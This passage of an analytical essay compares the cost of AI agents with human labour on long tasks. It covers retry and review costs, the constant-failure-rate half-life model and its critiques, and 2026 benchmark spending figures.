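| Review of one attempt | $144 | $14 |
| Agent retries until it succeeds | $408 | $25 |
| Agent tries once, then the engineer takes over if it fails | $924 | $48 |

Review accounts for about 70% of the cost of an attempt in both cases, so doubling the price of tokens would raise the cost per success by only about 30%. Even if tokens cost eight times as much, the 12-hour job would cost $1,248 with retries, which is still less than the engineer would cost.

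The retry figures are optimistic because agents often fail the same task on every attempt, as GPT-5 did on many of METR's tasks. A buyer who lets the agent try only once saves about 66% on the shorter task but only 36% on the longer one.

Saving on tokens can also raise the total cost if people have to redo more of the work, as *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) points out. If each attempt at the 12-hour task cost $30 instead of $60 but only 40% of attempts succeeded, the cost per success would rise from $408 to $435.

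Human review is a serious problem for the claim that cost per task will stay level. If checking still takes a tenth of the human working time, an agent with a 96-hour horizon needs $1,152 of review per attempt, or $2,304 per success. That is 5.6 times today's full cost of $408, even if the tokens are free. The cost of a finished job can stay within the strict tolerance only if checking gets faster, for example through automatic tests, which software often has but most other office work lacks.

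### Whether agents fail at a constant rate

The cost of retries depends on how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. The chance of finishing a task of length *t* is then

success rate = 2^(−*t*/*T*)

where *T* is the 50% horizon, which works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. One explanation is that a long task is a chain of small ones and that a failure in any of them ruins the whole.

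Under this model, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so the cost per success grows exponentially with length. The table uses a 12-hour half-life and the same $5 and $120 hourly rates, without review.

| Task | Success rate | Agent's cost per success | Engineer's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 50% | $120 | $1,440 |
| 24 hours | 25% | $480 | $2,880 |
| 48 hours | 6.25% | $3,840 | $5,760 |
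| 96 hours | 0.4% | $122,880 | $11,520 |

The agent is cheaper than the engineer for tasks of up to about 55 hours. Halving the price of tokens would raise that limit by only 12 hours, but doubling the half-life would double it to 110. With a 96-hour half-life, the agent would need two attempts on average at the 96-hour task, and the cost per success would fall from $122,880 to $960. If the constant-rate model is right, cheaper tokens can't help much with tasks far beyond a model's horizon, and longer autonomy has to come from more reliable models.

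The simple half-life model predicts an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon. The ratio was a quarter for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model in the data Ord used, and he considered that close enough. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found ratios between a sixth and a quarter across the AI models it tested. The ratio for Opus 4.6 is about a tenth, so the simple half-life model fits recent AI models less well.

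People don't seem to fail at a constant rate either. In METR's data, they completed about half of tasks at 1.5 hours and more than 20% at 12 hours. A constant failure rate would predict 0.4% at 12 hours. (Ord's essay gives 6.25% because it halves the success rate each time the task length doubles, instead of squaring it.) Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting their mistakes.

Later analyses found a similar pattern in agents, and Ord changed his mind. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) quotes him as concluding that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". That would make long tasks cheaper than the half-life model predicts.

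Zhao argues that time-horizon curves can't support this conclusion, because they mix tasks of different difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 40 hours on half its tasks and two hours on the rest. It completes about 35% of 20-hour tasks and 25% of 40-hour tasks. If a single constant failure rate produced the 35%, the agent would complete only 12.5% of 40-hour tasks. The failure rate therefore seems to fall as tasks get longer, even though it is constant for each kind of task, because almost all the successes on these long tasks are on the easier kind. Ord himself raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

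If the failure rate is constant, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as a single run of a two-hour task. Zhao found that, for five frontier models on METR's older task set, both runs succeeded more often than that. On the assumptions he lists, this rules out a constant or falling failure rate for those models. On METR's newer set, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times.

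One possible explanation is a rate that rises during a task. Another is that human working time is a poor guide to how hard a task is for a model. Zhao says only experiments on the same task at several lengths can distinguish the two. Under either explanation, the agreement between runs gives buyers reason to expect less from retries than the cost-of-pass formula implies.

### Measurements from 2026

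METR has since directly compared the cost of agents with human wages on one kind of work. METR (2026) defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which it makes as much progress as people would for the same money. The agent makes more progress than people below that budget and less above it. METR tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. It calculated that each 1% improvement takes people about $2,500 of labour, based on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates of the work involved.

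| Model | Expenditure horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | $0 |
| GPT-5.5 | $2,300 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $3,300 |

The newer models are competitive with people at budgets where the 2025 models made no real progress, which fits Greenblatt's account. But their returns still diminish, as Ord found. Opus 4.8 achieved a speedup of about 1.5% in a run with a budget of up to $10,000, and the contest's maintainer would accept only about 60% of it. At METR's rate, people would have achieved the full speedup for about $3,750.

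The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimate of what a 1% improvement costs people. If the true cost is $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 drops to $120, and if it is $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. Experiments on rented chips made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so free tokens would have cut the cost of those runs by less than a third. METR thinks its setup wasted money on experiments, but it doesn't expect that fixing this would change the horizons dramatically.

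Other tests show how much more the most expensive models cost on the same work. In *AgentTime* (2026), a set of 666 agent runs cost about $3,000 with OpenAI's Sol, $9,000 with Claude Fable 5.1 and $12,000 with Astra. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested models on long AI research tasks in June and July. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 0.790, and cost $89.90 a task, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.772 and cost $16.50.

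*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models up to three hours on each of 77 technical tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved 37 at an estimated $397 a task, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 32 at $68. The cost gap is probably smaller than it looks, because Sol's figure works out at about $2 per million tokens, half its listed input price since August. At the listed price, Sol would have cost at least $134 a task. Even at $134, Astra's extra spending comes to about $4,000 for each of its five additional solutions.

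These estimates also leave out the discount for cached input. If 95% of the tokens had been cached input, as in the earlier pricing example, Astra would have cost about $73 a task at September prices and $43 at its November successor's prices.

Most of the money was spent on tasks the models failed to solve. Astra cost an average of $664 on each unsolved task and $101 on each solved one. Including the unsolved tasks, it cost $838 per task solved. Across all the models, the first hour accounted for 18% of the spending and 58% of the solutions, while the third hour accounted for 51% of the spending and 21% of the solutions. Caching would reduce this imbalance, because the models reread the most text in the later steps.

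Astra found 34 of its 36 timed solutions in the first hour. If its spending followed the same pattern as the other models', most of it went on continuing runs that had already stalled. A one-hour limit would then have cut the cost per solved task from $838 to about $160 and lost two solutions. Li and colleagues don't report how long people would need for these tasks, so their results don't show the cost per hour of human work.
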